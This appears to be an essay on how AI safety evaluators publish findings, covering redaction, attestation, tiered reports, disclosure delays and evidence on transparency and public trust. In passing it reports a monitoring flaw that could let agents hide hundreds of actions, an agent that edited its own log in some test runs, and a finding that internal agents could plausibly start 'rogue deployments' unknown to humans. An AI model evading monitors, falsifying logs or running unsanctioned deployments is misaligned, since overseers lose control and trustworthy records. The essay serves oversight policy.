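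These terms are better than some earlier ones. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal team had reviewed and approved the post. Wijk and colleagues state on the first page of their report on the Hugging Face attack that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they did edit the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They also said that some of their decisions were influenced by a worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident.

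### Reading a report with the evidence removed

In a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring last summer, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. CNA reports that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

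Readers can still infer that the flaw existed on or before 21 July and that two organisations that had seen the code considered it real. OpenAI also had an opportunity to object, and negative findings that remain after a developer's review are usually credible. The company says it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, which it would be unlikely to say if the problem did not exist.

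Favorable findings lack this support because the developer has no reason to challenge them. The reader also can't tell from the summary whether an agent ever used the flaw, how difficult that would have been, or whether OpenAI removed something worse. Apollo's terms would at least have let the evaluators say that OpenAI had removed the technical details and explain how much this weakened their conclusions.

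The need for attestation also limits what reviewers can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was switched off for nine days. Apollo can report this if OpenAI formally attests to it or the system's records prove it. If OpenAI declines and there are no records, Apollo can say only that it asked for an attestation, didn't get one, and so can't vouch for the monitoring.

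How much the refusal reveals depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Say that 20% of the statements Apollo wants to use describe a serious fault, and that the company declines to attest to 60% of those but only 10% of the harmless ones. Then

P(serious | declined) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.60

The refusal raises the reader's estimate from 20% to 60%. But if the company declined 60% of the harmless requests as well, the estimate would stay at 20%. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to refuse routinely and blame its lawyers. Apollo could make this harder by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received, if its contract allows that.

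### Reasons for secrecy

Reviewers have good reasons to leave some details out. A full account of the monitoring flaw would have shown readers how to exploit it until OpenAI fixed it, and instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous permanently. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. Officials and researchers have not agreed on which details to withhold, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that a discussion among evaluators left the question open.

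SecureBio uses a published list of forbidden biological topics, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments, so that the developer isn't the only judge of what is dangerous. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it may withhold an unpatched vulnerability, but won't keep findings quiet to protect a company from competitive harm. It says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

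Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety evidence. If an agent learned to edit its log because of how the company rewarded it during training, other developers need to know about the reward to understand the behavior, but a rival would pay for the same information. A source told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

One argument for letting companies control what reviewers publish is that they will then show reviewers more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tested a generous version of this bargain with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge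 or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

The companies couldn't veto the report, but they had other protections. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth one did. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

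METR disclosed all of this itself, a good example of openness about gaps. The arrangement produced information that no outsider had seen before, which lends some support to the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. But letting companies leave without public notice protects those with the most to hide. A better rule would let companies leave at any time and let METR report that they had left.

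### Letting more people see more

The most obvious remedy is to write several versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary or redacted version for the public and a full one for the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. For the hospital ordering agent, reviewers could tell the public that the agent edited its log in 11 of 200 runs and that no agent should be able to do this. They might also tell other developers what kind of instruction triggered the edits, and give a government the complete transcripts.

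Tiered reporting works only if someone outside the company reads the fullest version. Transluce's full findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which isn't a public authority. A government reader, such as the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, could check that the public version is a fair summary. From January 2028, SB 315 in Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A summary could easily omit what the auditor wasn't allowed to see, so requiring a paragraph on that might be more useful than requiring a longer summary.

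Some findings need to stay secret only for a time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Since 2025 the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, without describing the flaw. AI reviewers could handle flaws in monitoring the same way. A deadline wouldn't suit a finding about how to make a pathogen, because no patch can make it safe to publish.

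Delaying publication can also give a company a reason to fix its problems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. The same rule could apply to AI developers, as long as the reviewers decide whether a fix is good enough.

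Published dissents also help by showing readers where the reviewers disagreed. The International AI Safety Report allows them, whereas the UN panel's "broad consensus" hides them. Research on how people react to dissents in court rulings is mixed. Zink, Spriggs and Scott found in *Courting the Public* (2009) that people were more willing to accept a Supreme Court decision when the judges were unanimous. Salamone's *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014) suggests that a dissent can sometimes make a ruling's opponents more willing to accept it, apparently because they see that somebody argued their side. A review body that wants its findings to be widely accepted might prefer unanimity, but its readers will learn more if it publishes real disagreements.

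Finally, a contract can require the developer to respond publicly, as Meta must respond to its Oversight Board. The response should appear alongside the report and address each finding, so that the developer can't answer a serious criticism with a general statement about its commitment to safety. The reviewers also need a way to check any fixes the developer claims to have made.

### Whether openness wins acceptance

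Most of these proposals assume that people will trust a body more if it is more open. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht tested that assumption in *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011). She gave people different amounts of information about how officials had set priorities in public health care, where treating one group of patients can mean refusing another. Learning more about the process tended to make the decisions seem less legitimate.

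*When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2014) compared kinds of openness. Participants read made-up accounts of representatives making a decision in a school. In some versions, the representatives met behind closed doors and gave no reasons. In others, they met behind closed doors but explained themselves carefully afterwards, and in others anyone could follow the whole process. Openness raised acceptance, but careful reasons given afterwards usually raised it as much as full access did. Full access raised it more only when the representatives behaved very well, listening to each other and arguing on the merits.

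In another 2014 experiment, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht found that openness helped more in everyday areas such as culture and leisure than where decisions involved trade-offs over life and health. AI safety reviews involve such trade-offs. Publishing a calculation that a 2% chance of disaster is acceptable might horrify people who would have accepted the conclusion without it.

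Other experiments have found losses of trust. In a small Dutch study by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, *Transparency of Public Decision-Making* (2010), people who read full minutes of a local council's discussions thought the council less competent than people who read nothing did. Those who saw only a restricted version thought it less honest. He and three colleagues later ran an experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), and found effects that were weak and sometimes negative, particularly in South Korea.

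The result for the restricted minutes should worry anyone who publishes redacted reports, although one small study about a town council is weak evidence. Admitting specific limits may be less risky. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure, such as an unemployment estimate, lowered trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. By analogy, reviewers should write "we saw 1,300 transcripts but none from earlier training" rather than "our access was limited".

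None of these experiments involved an AI review body, and they measured acceptance rather than accuracy. If openness reveals that a body is careless, people ought to trust it less. The findings give reviewers a reason to explain their decisions well and spend less effort broadcasting their meetings, but they don't justify hiding evidence that outsiders need.

### Forests and fisheries

Private certification has a longer record. Auld and Gulbrandsen's *Transparency in Nonstate Certification* (2010) compares two organisations that let products carry a label if an outside certifier approves how they were produced. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, covers wood and paper. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which the conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever set up a few years later, covers fish.

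Auld and Gulbrandsen distinguish procedural transparency, which lets outsiders see how a body makes rules and conducts audits, from outcome transparency, which lets them see the results. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) offered some of each, but for different reasons. The FSC treated openness and consultation as goals in themselves. It gives its environmental, social and business members equal voting weight, so a campaigner who learns something troubling can also vote on the rules. The MSC used openness to improve its assessments and win support, while a smaller group at the top kept control of decisions. Auld and Gulbrandsen conclude that openness has to be judged together with who holds power.

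Publishing detailed reports may not make a review body more credible if outsiders have little power to act on them. MSC certifiers publish such reports on each fishery, and critics can use them to object before the fishery gets its label. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) counted 19 formal objections, only one of which had stopped a certification. Christian's own organisation had been among the objectors, and the count leaves out any extra conditions that certifiers imposed in response. But conservation groups that had read the reports, paid experts and lost nearly every time had little reason to find the label more credible.
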